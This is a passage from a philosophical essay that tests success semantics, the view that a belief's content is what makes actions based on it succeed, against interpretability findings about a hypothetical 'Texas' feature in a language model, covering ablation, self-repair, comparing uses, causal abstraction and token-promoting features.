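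A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a feature, though it would be stronger if the same method worked on other features in the same layer. A successful attempt is better evidence of use, but still limited. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up. When researchers amplified this feature and asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model named the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model talks about, but not what it contributes when the model correctly answers a question about bridges.

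### When a network makes up for a missing feature

Ablation can also miss a contribution because other parts of the network make up for what has been removed. This is called self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) call it the hydra effect.

Suppose the "Texas" feature adds 3 points to the lead that "Austin" has over the next most likely answer, and the shortcut from "Dallas" adds 1, for a total lead of 4 points. If we ablate the "Texas" feature and nothing else changes, "Austin" still leads by 1 point. The model's accuracy stays the same, so the feature gets no credit on the contribution test, although it provided three quarters of the lead.

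With self-repair, the shortcut becomes stronger when the "Texas" feature is missing. If the shortcut then adds 3 points instead of 1, the lead falls only from 4 points to 3. Even measuring the lead would suggest that the feature had contributed 1 point, when it had contributed 3. To detect the repair, a researcher has to compare what the feature adds in the intact network with how far the lead falls after ablation.

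This is a problem for any account on which a feature contributes to success only if the network would do worse without it. If one person locks a door that someone else would otherwise have locked, the first person still locked it. Similarly, the "Texas" feature may produce "Austin" even if the network would have reached that answer some other way without it.

The shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku could serve as a backup. But when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features without switching on any others, the probability of "Austin" fell from 98% to below 10%, so the shortcut didn't make up for the loss. They had set the features to a negative value, which can work against "Austin" as well as remove support for it. The shortcut might have compensated better if they had only set the features to zero.

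Beckmann and Queloz argue that parallel mechanisms of this kind make a model's understanding radically different from a person's. These mechanisms also complicate the holism objection, because a network with a backup route could still succeed when the feature is wrong or missing. That success would not be luck, since the backup route also depends on Dallas being in Texas.

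## Can comparing many uses isolate one feature's content?

The boy who went to the garage for cookies failed because he had a false belief about where the cupboard was. The usual reply to the holism objection is that we can't tell what each belief contributes from one action, but we can work it out by comparing actions in which that belief combines with different ones.

### Solving for several beliefs at once

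Nanay sets out the reply most clearly, citing David Papineau. Whyte and Dokic and Engel rely on it too. Suppose that a belief, B1, leads to three actions and has different partners each time:

- A1 succeeds if B1, B2 and B3 are true.
- A2 succeeds if B1, B4 and B5 are true.
- A3 succeeds if B1, B6 and B7 are true.

The content of B1 is whatever guarantees the success of A1 when B2 and B3 are true, the success of A2 when B4 and B5 are true, and so on. We don't know the contents of B1's partners (B2, B3 and so on) either, so we have to find them all together, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations. We can't solve for x using only x + y = 5 and x + z = 7, but with a third equation, y + z = 6, we get x = 3. Similarly, we need some actions that involve B1's partners but not B1.

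This solves the problem of the garage. When the boy fetches cookies, he relies on one belief about the cookies and another about the cupboard. When he fetches cereal from the same cupboard, he relies only on the belief about the cupboard, and when he decides not to buy more cookies, he relies only on the belief about the cookies. That decision is good wherever the cupboard is, so the cupboard's location isn't part of what he believes about the cookies. But if we had looked only at his trips to fetch cookies, we would have kept the garage in the content of that belief. The method works only if we reach the same answer whichever actions we start from.

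As González de Prado Salas reports, Dokic and Engel describe a belief's truth condition as the "invariant" across all the sets of beliefs it belongs to. Taken literally, this leaves out part of the belief's content. The only requirement shared by eating one cookie and taking them all to school is that at least one cookie is in the cupboard, but the boy believes that they all are. Whyte's principle avoids this problem by including whatever any of the actions requires. A defender therefore needs to remove the requirements that belong to other beliefs, which are hard to identify, and then combine everything that is left.

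### Three uses of the Texas feature

Suppose a network uses its "Texas" feature to name the state's capital, largest city and governor. Each use has its own lookup, a step that retrieves one fact about a given state. All three lookups send their results to the same output stage, which turns them into words.

| Use | What success requires |
|---|---|
| Naming the capital | The city is in Texas; the capital lookup works; the output stage works |
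| Naming the largest city | The city is in Texas; the largest-city lookup works; the output stage works |
| Naming the governor | The city is in Texas; the governor lookup works; the output stage works |

Each lookup appears in only one row, so comparing the rows removes all three and leaves "the city is in Texas" and "the output stage works".

We can see the same thing in the selection test. Suppose a researcher asks all three questions about the cities in the 200 earlier prompts. For each question, the network is right on 144 of the 160 prompts about Texan cities and 4 of the other 40. The lookup causes 8 of the 16 failures on Texan cities, and these occur on different prompts for each question. The capital lookup, for example, fails on the 8 prompts that are longer than 100 words. The output stage causes the other 8 failures, which occur on the same prompts for every question because those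 prompts end with a stray space.

| Candidate condition | Rise: capital | Rise: largest city | Rise: governor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city is in Texas | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same, and the prompt has at most 100 words | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| The same as the first, and the prompt has no stray space | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If the researcher had asked only about capitals, the test would have made prompt length part of the feature's content. With three questions it doesn't, because long prompts don't interfere with the other two lookups. But the stray space interferes with every use in the same way, so the test still makes its absence part of the content. Adding more questions won't help if their answers go through the same output stage.

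Comparing uses also helps with the damaged capital step that produced "Baton Rouge" whenever the "Texas" feature was active. In that use, the rise was 1.00 for "the city is in Louisiana" and −0.25 for "the city is in Texas". Suppose the other two lookups still work as before, and none of their 4 right answers about non-Texan cities concern Louisiana. The average rise is then 0.45 for Texas and −0.19 for Louisiana, so the test correctly attributes the error to the capital step.

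However, this result depends on how we count uses. The researcher might also ask where the state's legislature meets and where its governor works. If the network answers both questions with the damaged capital step, three of the five questions favour Louisiana, and the averages become 0.17 for Texas and 0.29 for Louisiana. We can avoid this by counting questions that go through the same lookup as one use, but then we have to look inside the network to count the uses.

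### Subtracting what other features need

González de Prado Salas discusses Brandom's suggestion for removing conditions like the one about the output stage. We compare an action based on the belief with actions based on other sets of beliefs that don't include it, and keep only the requirements that the other actions don't share. For example, a "French" feature might help to translate a sentence. The translation also requires a working output stage and no stray space. Subtracting the translation's requirements from those for using the "Texas" feature leaves "the city is in Texas", which is the answer we wanted.

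González de Prado Salas objects that subtraction also removes content that the belief really has, if other beliefs share it. The network's "California" and "Texas" features are both useful only when the city is in the United States. If we subtract what the uses of "California" need, we remove "the city is in the United States" from the content of "Texas". This leaves "the city is in Texas or outside the United States", the weakest condition that gives "Texas" when we add back what we removed. On that account, the "Texas" feature would be correct when active on a prompt about Toulouse.

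We could instead subtract only what the uses of every feature need. The translation doesn't need any city to be in the United States, so this requirement would stay in the content of "Texas", but we would still subtract the output stage. Blackburn makes a similar suggestion for background conditions such as oxygen and gravity. But some conditions matter to several beliefs but not to all. González de Prado Salas imagines a bird whose every attempt to catch a flying insect depends on certain atmospheric conditions. If its hunt for worms under water doesn't depend on them, this method leaves them in the content of its representation of the insect.

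A network could easily have a part like this. Suppose one step carries information about US states from the middle of the prompt to the end, where the lookups need it. The uses of "Texas" and "California" both depend on this step, but translating from French doesn't. If we subtract everything that the uses of at least one other feature need, we remove this step from the content of "Texas", but we also remove "the city is in the United States". If we subtract only what the uses of every feature need, we keep both. To remove one and keep the other, we would already have to know which of them was part of the content.

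Excluding conditions about the network's own parts wouldn't help either, because we could restate many of them as conditions on the prompt, such as that it contains no stray space.

The hardest conditions to remove are those shared by all the uses of one feature but not by the uses of any other. To show that such conditions are always possible, González de Prado Salas imagines a wizard whose spell defeats exactly the actions someone would base on a particular belief. Superposition could have the same effect in a network. Suppose that the direction for "Texas" overlaps with the direction for "opera", so that whenever both features are active, every lookup receives a garbled version of the state. All three uses of "Texas" then fail on a prompt about Houston Grand Opera. The uses of "French" and "California" don't fail in this way, so neither version of subtraction removes the condition. The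 feature's content comes out as "the city is in Texas and the text is not about opera", and the feature counts as wrong about Houston.

### The boiling water

González de Prado Salas gives an everyday example of how hard it is to remove every obstacle by comparing actions. Someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling and uses it to cook fresh pasta. This fails if the pasta is rotten, so the action's success condition includes the pasta being good. To remove that requirement, we look for an action that doesn't involve pasta, such as using the water to mark 100°C on a thermometer. But this action has a different obstacle, because enough salt in the water raises its boiling point and spoils the measurement, although salty water is fine for pasta.

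So far the method works, because each action removes the other's obstacle. But at very low air pressure, water boils at a much lower temperature, which spoils both the pasta and the measurement. We can add a third action that low pressure doesn't affect, such as showing a child what bubbles look like. But all three actions may still share other obstacles. For example, someone might knock over the pot a second after the pasta, the thermometer or the child arrives. We can keep adding actions, but we may never remove the last shared obstacle.

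González de Prado Salas's objection is about what determines a belief's content, not just how hard that content is to discover. According to success semantics, the content depends on what the agent is disposed to do, and those dispositions may be too few to separate the content from every obstacle. This is most likely for animals and young children, who use each belief in only a few ways, but it can also happen with adults. Someone in the eleventh century could have had definite beliefs about chairs without being able to conceive of using one in the absence of gravity. Nothing this person was disposed to do would then separate "there is a chair here" from "there is a chair here and gravity is normal".

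Also counting the actions a person would perform if they had a wider range of ideas may not settle the content of their belief. There are many ways to widen someone's ideas, different ways could give the belief different contents, and the theory has no rule for choosing among them.

### Are networks better placed than people?

The list of obstacles to success is less open-ended for a network than for a person. When a network answers questions about US states, most of the obstacles other than mistakes in the answer key are inside the network, which has a finite number of parts. The list may still be far too long to check, because a fault can depend on a combination of parts and on the prompt.

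Researchers can also make comparisons that are impossible with people. They can run a network repeatedly from exactly the same state, changing only the question, and they can intervene on one part at a time. To find out whether the stray space affects the "Texas" feature or the output stage, they could take the output stage's activity from the same prompt without the space and patch it into the run with the space. If all three answers are then correct while the "Texas" feature stays as it was, the fault was in the output stage. Self-repair makes experiments that disable a part harder to interpret.

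These experiments can show what the network's success depends on but not, by themselves, which of those things the feature represents. Being able to repair a failure without changing the feature isn't enough to rule out the feature as the cause. For example, we could correct the network's answers about Shreveport by making all three lookups give the answers for Louisiana when the "Texas" feature is active.

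This repair would ruin the answers about Dallas, whereas repairing the output stage wouldn't ruin anything. So a better rule is to blame a later step if changing it would correct the failures without causing new ones. This rule gives the right result for the stray space, and for opera if we can stop the two directions from interfering. It works for Shreveport only if the lookups can use nothing except the "Texas" feature. Otherwise, we could build a lookup that checked for the word "Shreveport" and answered correctly in spite of the feature. With that restriction, no lookup can get both Dallas and Shreveport right, because the feature is active for both. We are then using facts about what activates the feature as well as facts about success.

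Experiments can't isolate the content of a feature that has too few uses. If the network uses its "Texas" feature only to name capitals, running the network more often won't reveal another use. Researchers could train a new step to use the feature for something else, but the content would then depend partly on their choice of training, as it does with the probe for hidden knowledge. The same problem arises in deciding how to widen the ideas of someone in the eleventh century.

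### Content from a causal model

Another approach is to describe the whole computation at once and work out a feature's content from the feature's place in that computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding co-wrote, uses causal models to explain what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value, usually from the values of other variables.

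A model for the Texas example could have four variables: City, Question, State and Answer. State is the state that contains City, and Answer is the fact about State that Question asks for. The network implements this model if we can translate its activity into values of these variables in a way that also holds when we intervene. In other words:

translation of (the network's run after an intervention) = the model's run after the matching intervention.

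A high-level model that matches a more detailed system in this way is called a causal abstraction of the system. Researchers test for a match with interchange interventions, which are activation patching experiments whose results the high-level model predicts. For example, they run the network on a prompt about Oakland and record the activity that translates as "State = California". Then they run it on a prompt about Dallas while holding that part of the network at the recorded activity. The high-level model predicts "Sacramento" if the prompt is about the state's capital and "Los Angeles" if it is about the state's largest city.

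One city from each of the 50 states and three questions give 50 × 49 × 3 = 7,350 such swaps. The recorded activity can also come from a prompt with a different question. If activity recorded while the network was naming California's governor still leads to "Sacramento" when the question is about capitals, that is evidence that the activity carries the state without the question. Lindsey and colleagues made all five of their swaps on a prompt about capitals, so they tested only one use. They also set features to several times their normal strength, whereas an interchange intervention uses activity the network produced on a real input.

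The paper's example is a task with two shapes and two faces, where the answer is yes if the shapes are the same and the faces have the same expression, or if the shapes differ and the expressions differ. One algorithm compares the shapes, compares the expressions, and then checks whether the two results agree. If a child solves the task this way, some state in the child has the content "those two faces have the same expression". The variable for this state gets its content from its role, because the faces determine its value, which helps determine the answer. If a network implements the same algorithm, a natural suggestion is that the part corresponding to the variable inherits this content.

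The part may be a pair of units rather than a single neuron, as in a small network that the paper constructs by hand. One unit holds the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't, and the other does the same with the inputs swapped. The two units are equal exactly when the inputs are the same. In earlier work on a network trained on the task, Geiger and colleagues found no group of neurons that matched the variable. They did find a match after rotating the space of activations, which let them look at directions instead of neurons.

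Causal abstraction deals with one part of the holism objection well, because it can show what a feature does even when the network gives wrong answers. If the capital lookup turns Texas into "Baton Rouge", we can put the same mistake into the causal model, which will then predict the network's wrong answers.

But a match doesn't determine what we should call the values of State. Suppose we swap the labels "Texas" and "Louisiana" and change the rules to fit, so that the model puts Dallas in Louisiana and lists Texas's governor as Louisiana's. The new model makes the same predictions under every intervention. We prefer the original labels because they make more of the rules true of the actual states. This is much like success semantics, except that here we judge a whole set of labels by how well all the steps do.

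That judgment assumes that "Dallas" in the prompt already stands for one city and "Austin" in the answer for another. The paper openly assumes that the inputs and outputs have content, sets aside how they get it, and addresses only the states in between. Success semantics also assumes that the outputs have content if success means giving a correct answer. Both approaches can therefore help us extend content from the inputs and outputs to the states between them, but with this standard of success, neither explains how the inputs and outputs get their content.

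### When the match is only approximate

In the model, State is the state containing City, but the network's "Texas" feature is active on the prompt about Shreveport. The model would fit the network better if its rule had an exception that put Shreveport in Texas. Strictly speaking, the network implements the model with the exception, not the simpler one. But in the model with the exception, State has the value the rule assigns it, so the feature hasn't misrepresented anything, which is the disjunction problem again. The paper accepts that misrepresentation seems to depend on our sometimes preferring a model that fits the network less accurately.

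It suggests two reasons for doing so. The simpler model may better predict what the network will do in new cases, or the larger system may treat the network's response as an error and tend to correct it. The success of the answers is another reason. The exception lets us predict that the network will say "Austin" for Shreveport, but that answer is still wrong, and the simpler model identifies the step that has to change for the network to answer correctly.

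Comparing uses helps us find the faulty step. If the error is in identifying the state, the network should give the capital, largest city and governor of Texas when asked about Shreveport, and replacing the "Texas" activity with "Louisiana" activity should correct all three answers. If the error is in the capital lookup, only the capital should be wrong. A researcher could then ask for the state bird, and the answer "mockingbird" would be further evidence of an error in identifying the state, because the mockingbird is the state bird of Texas and Louisiana's is the brown pelican.

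Even a perfect match can mean very little if we allow any translation. The paper reports a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, with no limit on the translation, any network that solves a task, is large enough, and loses almost no information from one layer to the next will match any algorithm for that task. We could therefore find a State variable in a network that never works out which state a city is in. These translations are extremely convoluted, and Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in practice. Most interpretability research allows only linear translations, which rules out many of these cases. However, some networks may have representations that no linear translation can find.

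The paper keeps the broad definition of implementation but argues that a good explanation should also predict behaviour beyond the cases used to find the match. For example, we would expect a child who has learned to compare relations in general to manage arrows pointing up and down as well as faces. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task. In one such task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

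A researcher could use the Texas feature's other roles in the same way, by fitting the translation on questions about capitals alone and then testing it on questions about governors and largest cities. If swapping in "California" activity changed those answers too, it would be much harder to dismiss the match as a product of the fitting. If it changed only the answers about capitals, the activity might represent only which capital to name.

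## Is it enough that a correct feature makes success likelier, or explains it?

Success is hard to guarantee when a stuck door, a stray space or a damaged capital step can always prevent it. Bence Nanay and Simon Blackburn both drop the requirement that a correct representation guarantee success. Nanay requires only that it make success more likely. Blackburn looks at actions that succeed and asks what explains their success.

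### The state just before the action

Nanay limits the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede an action and guide it. To pick up an apple, someone has to represent its position, size and weight so that they know where to reach, how wide to open their hand and how hard to lift. Nanay thinks every bodily action needs a state like this, including the actions of animals that may have no beliefs. He leaves the content of beliefs to another theory.

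He uses a demonstration from science museums to argue that these states aren't beliefs. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, then try to throw a ball into a basket. They miss at first but learn to correct for the shift. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and need several more throws to recover. During those last throws, the basket looks to be straight ahead, and they believe it is. Their beliefs stay the same while their aim improves, so whatever guides the throw can't be a belief or something they infer from their beliefs.

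According to Nanay, success is more probable if a pragmatic representation is correct than if it is incorrect. But true beliefs also raise the probability of success in what he calls a weak sense, which depends on the agent's other beliefs. The boy's true belief about the cookies makes him more likely to get one, but not if he thinks that the cupboard is in the garage. Nanay requires a strong sense, in which a correct representation raises the probability of success regardless of what else is going on in the agent's mind.

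We can write the difference out. Let C be the condition under which a representation is correct, and let K be everything else in the agent's mind. The comparison is:

P(success, given C and K) > P(success, given not-C and K).

In the weak sense, this has to hold only when K contains no errors that would misdirect the action, while in the strong sense it has to hold for every K. Someone who is right about the apple's position, size and weight is more likely to get hold of it, whatever false beliefs they have about other things. The apple might explode when they touch it, but that only makes success less than certain. Nanay adds that the comparison assumes the agent performs the action, because no representation would help someone who was paralysed.

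A representation can make several actions more likely to succeed. The state that guides someone in grasping an apple also helps them to reach for it, since reaching is part of grasping. Nanay's final definition therefore uses the largest such action. It says that C is the correctness condition of a pragmatic representation if and only if two conditions are met. C must raise, in the strong sense, the probability that the action the representation immediately precedes will succeed, and that action must not be a proper part of any other action that the representation makes more likely to succeed.

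For the state that guides grasping, the largest action is grasping. The state also helps with lifting the apple, but only in the weak sense, because someone with the wrong idea of how to lift apples could grasp one correctly and still fail to lift it. The state's content is therefore whatever makes grasping more likely to succeed.

This content is quite thin. The film actor Cary Grant was born Archibald Leach, so a woman who slaps Leach also slaps Grant. Neither action is part of the other, so one representation seems to guide two actions. Nanay accepts this, because her hand makes the same movement in both. The representation concerns the position and angle of the man's face, and she needs other states, such as beliefs and intentions, to represent who he is.

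Nanay concludes that his account avoids the holism objection because the agent's other beliefs can't cancel the contribution of a correct pragmatic representation. He doesn't deny that beliefs depend on one another. So if he is right, the objection doesn't apply to pragmatic representations, but he hasn't answered it for the beliefs that Blackburn and Whyte were discussing.

### Too many conditions make success likelier

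González de Prado Salas objects that Nanay's definition doesn't select a single content, even for simple actions. When a frog in the Northern Hemisphere shoots its tongue at a fly, it is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is also in the Northern Hemisphere, and more likely still if the fly is on the correct side of its visual field. But we wouldn't say that the frog represents either of these conditions.

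Some of the conditions are even incompatible. The frog's tongue may drift slightly to the right of the spot it aims at, so the frog is more likely to catch a fly just to the right of that spot than a fly that could be anywhere else. González de Prado Salas therefore argues that the spot itself and the position just to its right both satisfy Nanay's definition, although the fly can't be in both.

The same thing happens with the "Texas" feature. In the earlier example, the rise in success was 0.80 for "the city is in Texas", 0.71 for "the city is in the American South" and 0.21 for "the city is Dallas", so all three conditions make success more likely. If 40 of the 200 prompts name Houston and the network gets 36 of them right, "the city is Houston" also has a positive rise, of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, even though no city is both Dallas and Houston.

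An obvious repair is to choose the condition that raises the probability of success the most, as the selection test does. As we saw, the content can then include the absence of obstacles, such as wind for the frog or long prompts for the network. González de Prado Salas points out that the content can also become too precise, even when there are no obstacles.

Suppose the frog represents only that the fly is somewhere in a certain region, and aims at the middle of that region. Of 200 flies, 20 are in the middle, and the frog catches 18 of them. Another 80 are elsewhere in the region, and it catches 40. The remaining 100 are outside the region, and it catches none. The rise for "the fly is in the region" is 0.58 − 0 = 0.58, and the rise for "the fly is in the middle" is 0.90 − 0.22 = 0.68. The repair therefore assigns the content "the fly is in the middle", although the frog represents only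 that the fly is in the region. Similarly, if the network answered questions about Dallas well but questions about other Texan cities poorly, the repair could assign "Dallas" to a feature that is equally active for all of them.

Nanay could say that only normal circumstances count, but this wouldn't solve the problem of the middle of the region, where nothing abnormal happens. It would also make his revision unnecessary, because Whyte could limit his guarantee to normal circumstances, as Perry did, without mentioning probability.

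### Changing the capital step

Even if we could choose among the conditions, the strong sense would be a problem for features, because whether a correct feature makes success more likely depends on what the rest of the network does with it. The table shows the earlier example with three versions of the capital step. In the altered version, the step usually names the capital of a state next to Texas, such as Louisiana or New Mexico.

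| Capital step | Right on Texan cities | Right on other cities | Rise in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 144 of 160 (0.90) | 4 of 40 (0.10) | 0.80 |
| Damaged | 16 of 160 (0.10) | 4 of 40 (0.10) | 0 |
| Altered | 8 of 160 (0.05) | 12 of 40 (0.30) | −0.25 |

The "Texas" feature is the same in every row. With the sound step, the network is more likely to succeed when the city is in Texas. With the damaged step, whether the city is in Texas makes no difference, and with the altered step, the network is less likely to succeed when it is. So the condition raises the probability of success only in the weak sense. The same is true of any feature whose effect on the answer depends on a lot of later computation, since changing that computation could reverse the effect.

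Nanay might reply that the capital step is more like an arm than a belief. He requires a correct representation to make success likelier whatever else is in the agent's mind, and faulty nerves or muscles aren't in the mind. But the capital step stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, so it is more like knowledge than a muscle. Even if we treated it as a muscle, a correct feature still wouldn't make success likelier in the damaged network, so the feature would have no content on Nanay's definition.

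He could also appeal to the assumption that the agent performs the action. If the network answers "Austin", the answer is right if the city is in Texas and wrong otherwise, whatever condition the capital step is in. But when the feature is active, the altered network usually answers "Baton Rouge" or "Santa Fe". If we assume it performs one of those actions, it succeeds when the city is in Louisiana or New Mexico, respectively. So on this reply, the later step determines what the feature represents.

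The altered network also shows why Nanay needs to say more about lucky success. In *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations* (2022), Foxall and Pinheiro complain that he overlooks cases in which an incorrect representation happens to be useful. In Shojaeenejad's example, someone wrongly represents a laptop as too heavy to lift with one hand, so they use both. They do need both hands, but only because the laptop is glued to the desk. Shojaeenejad answers that the mistake led to success this time but doesn't generally make success more likely. That is a good answer for the laptop, but in the altered network the feature's mistakes do make success more likely, with a success rate of 0.30 when the city is not in Texas and 0.05 when it is.

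Shojaeenejad applies strong probability-raising to whole sets of beliefs and sees no need to limit the theory to pragmatic representations. A set has content C if it tends to combine with desires to cause behaviour that C would make more likely to succeed, whatever the agent's other representations are.

This deals with the boy's mistake about the garage, because his belief about the cupboard is now in the set. But getting from the set to a single belief still requires comparing sets, which may all share the same obstacles. For a network, we would also have to decide whether the set includes what the capital step has stored. If it doesn't, altering the step can still reverse the effect of a set of correct features. If it does, we can treat the altered step as containing false beliefs about capitals, but we can't treat a noisy step that way.

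### Features that act directly on the output

Nanay's theory should work best for features with little or no computation after them, since these are the most obvious counterpart of the states that immediately precede an action. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives some idea of where such features are. Liu and Deng examined sparse autoencoder features in two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 and in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using the networks' weights and without collecting passages on which each feature is active.

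The last step of a language model multiplies its activations by a matrix, called the unembedding, to score every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature would promote if no later layer changed anything. Liu and Deng looked for features that promote a coherent group of tokens. They required the top ten tokens to have similar spellings, the model to represent those tokens similarly, and the feature's effect to be concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed, from Gemma-2-9B, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Another promotes "your" in several languages.

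In Llama, almost no features in the first layers passed, but the proportion rose steadily to over 50% in the last layer. In Gemma, the proportion was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, averaging about 25%. Unlike Llama, Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so some of the early features that passed in Gemma may be recognising an input token rather than preparing an output. The percentages depend on Liu and Deng's thresholds, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they changed them.

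They checked the results by ablating each of 100 features in a layer, on the prompt where it was most active, and measuring the change in the score of its top token. They did the same for a comparison feature of similar size that was active at the same position but didn't promote a coherent group of tokens. Across the layers they tested in Gemma-2-9B and Llama, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the original features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. So the weights were useful for predicting which features would affect particular tokens.

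Other features work by changing which tokens the next attention layer attends to. Liu and Deng found features that direct a token's attention to a few targets, and others that attract attention from later tokens. These interactions were strongest overall in the middle layers of both kinds of model. In Gemma and in the later layers of Llama, features that promote recognisable tokens tended to be less involved in attention, though the two groups overlapped a lot. Many features in the middle of a network therefore seem far from being immediate antecedents of action in Nanay's sense. A "Texas" feature that affects the answer only through a capital lookup would be too.

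So consider a feature in the last layer that promotes "Austin". Suppose that it adds an amount d to the score of "Austin" and leaves the other scores alone. If the probability of "Austin" would have been p without the feature, it becomes:

p × e^d / (1 − p + p × e^d).

This is greater than p whenever d is positive and p is between 0 and 1, regardless of the other features. The feature therefore always helps if "Austin" is the right answer and always hurts if it isn't. This seems to be strong probability-raising, but Nanay's definition requires something slightly different. Suppose other features strongly favour "Houston", and the "Austin" feature adds 3 to the score of "Austin".

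| Right answer | Its probability without the feature | Its probability with the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2% | 29% | +27 points |
| Houston | 96% | 69% | −27 points |

When the "Austin" feature is active, the network has a 69% chance of being right if the answer is "Houston" and a 29% chance if it is "Austin". Because of what the other features are doing, success is less likely when the feature is correct than when it is incorrect, so the feature fails Nanay's strong condition.

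We can repair this by looking at how much the feature adds to the network's chance of success, shown in the last column, instead of the overall chance. Whether the feature raises or lowers that chance depends only on whether "Austin" is the right answer. Nanay may not need this repair for people, because a single pragmatic representation covers everything relevant to the movement. In a network, many features contribute to every output, so the closest counterpart of a pragmatic representation may be the whole pattern of activity in the last layer. That would give us a content for the pattern but not for each feature.

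With the repair, the content of the "Austin" feature is that "Austin" is the right next token. This is as thin as the content of the state that guides the slap. The same feature could help the model name the capital of Texas or give the first name of the spy played by Mike Myers, just as the same movement of the hand slaps Leach and Grant. It doesn't represent which of the two the model is being asked for. Features earlier in the network would have to do that, and the strong condition fails for those features.

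Features do have one advantage over people's pragmatic representations, which is that claims about them are easier to test. Foxall and Pinheiro doubt that psychologists could test what a pragmatic representation represents. If psychologists ask someone to describe it, they learn about a belief instead. If they infer it from the person's movements, they are using the behaviour that the representation was supposed to explain. Researchers can read from a network's weights which tokens a feature promotes, then test that prediction by ablating the feature.

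### Explaining the successes

Blackburn's proposal could apply to features anywhere in a network. He holds that if an action based on a belief succeeds, and not by accident, then the world was as the agent believed.

He states the proposal for the parts of a belief, because people rarely or never act on some whole sentences. In the definition that González de Prado Salas quotes, a part refers to a thing if and only if actual and possible actions based on representations containing that part are "typically successful, when they are, at least partly because of something about" the thing. So the boy's trip to the garage doesn't count against his belief being about cookies. If he goes to the kitchen another day and finds them, he succeeds partly because of something about the cookies, namely that they were in the cupboard.

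On this definition, the "Texas" feature refers to Texas if the right answers based on it are typically right partly because of something about Texas, such as its containing Dallas. In the undamaged network, 144 of the 148 right answers (97%) are about Texan cities, compared with 80% of all the prompts, so the successes are clearly connected with Texas. After the damage to the capital step, 16 of the 20 right answers are about Texan cities, which is 80%, the same as among all the prompts.

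The connection disappears when the rise in success is zero because Texan cities are more common among the successes than among the prompts if and only if the rise is positive. If Blackburn used only these proportions, he would have the same problem with the damaged network as Nanay does.

But Blackburn asks for an explanation of the successes, which may tell us more than how often they occur. Suppose the damaged capital step still works one time in ten. We could take the 16 prompts about Texan cities that the network got right and replace the "Texas" activity with "California" activity. If the answers changed to "Sacramento", that would be good evidence that the original answers depended on the feature and on the city being in Texas. Blackburn could then say that the feature still refers to Texas, even though the success rate doesn't rise. This is an advantage over both the selection test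 and Nanay's definition.

Blackburn doesn't always have this advantage. The 16 right answers might have come from a shortcut between "Dallas" and "Austin". Swapping in "California" would then leave the answers unchanged, and none of the successes would be based on the feature. If the damage were complete, there would be no successes to explain. Blackburn would have to turn to the feature's other uses, such as naming the governor, or to possible uses.

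His definition does include possible actions, but it doesn't specify which ones matter. The feature's successes would be due to facts about Texas if somebody repaired the capital step, but to facts about Louisiana if somebody made the step answer "Baton Rouge". As before, calling only the first change a repair assumes that the feature was supposed to stand for Texas.

### Accidents and interests

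Blackburn also has to exclude accidental successes, like that of the traveller with the fast watch. González de Prado Salas doubts that Blackburn can do this without assuming the content he wants to explain. Counting the most common kind of success as normal won't work, because in the altered network 12 of the 20 right answers are about cities outside Texas, and we would describe those successes as two errors cancelling out.

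A better reply is to call a success accidental if it would easily have been a failure in a similar case. We can test this in a network by changing the prompt. The altered capital step might output "Santa Fe" for Albuquerque but "Baton Rouge" for Roswell, which is also in New Mexico. Its success with Albuquerque would then be accidental, and we can tell this without deciding what the "Texas" feature represents.

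This reply excludes errors that cancel out occasionally but not those that do so systematically. A step that always outputs "Baton Rouge" would be right for Shreveport, New Orleans and every other city in Louisiana. It would still succeed when the city changed, so its successes wouldn't count as accidents. Some philosophers instead define normal success by the system's history, which makes the damage or alteration a departure from normal.

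González de Prado Salas also objects that what counts as an explanation depends on what we want to know. When a bird catches an insect, someone studying flight might explain its success by describing the air. Someone else might leave out the air and even the insect's path, although the bird might represent that path. If reference depended on which explanation we gave, it would depend on our interests.

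Blackburn suggests considering the total explanation of a success, which would remove the need to choose. But a total explanation presumably includes everything that made the success possible. For the network, that would include the working output stage and the absence of a stray space, as well as the fact that the city is in Texas. Any condition shared by all the feature's uses would be part of every total explanation.

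Blackburn also mentions that explanations answer contrastive questions, which seems the more promising reply. If we ask why the network was right today when it was wrong yesterday, the answer may be that someone fixed the output stage. If we ask why "Austin" was right for this prompt when "Sacramento" would have been wrong, the answer is that the city is in Texas, not California. The output stage works equally well in both cases, so it isn't part of the answer.

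We would still need a reason to prefer the second question. The network may provide one, because "Texas" and "California" features can take each other's place as inputs to the same lookups. We would then compare the feature with the others that could replace it. This makes the choice depend less on our interests, but only if we can identify those alternatives from their connections and not from the labels researchers gave them.

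Peter Godfrey-Smith worries more generally that if we define content in terms of success, the two may be too closely connected for content to explain success. Saying that the network succeeded because it correctly represented Texas might be like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends theories like Ramsey's and Blackburn's against this charge, arguing that content can explain success, but only if we accept a theory that links the two.

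The charge seems too strong for features. When we say that an answer about Dallas was right because the feature correctly represented the city as being in Texas, we identify which fact about the city the success depended on. We can then expect the network to be right about Houston and wrong about Shreveport when the same feature is active, which we couldn't have learned from the right answer about Dallas alone.

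## Can success in training fix content, and is that content about the world or about text?

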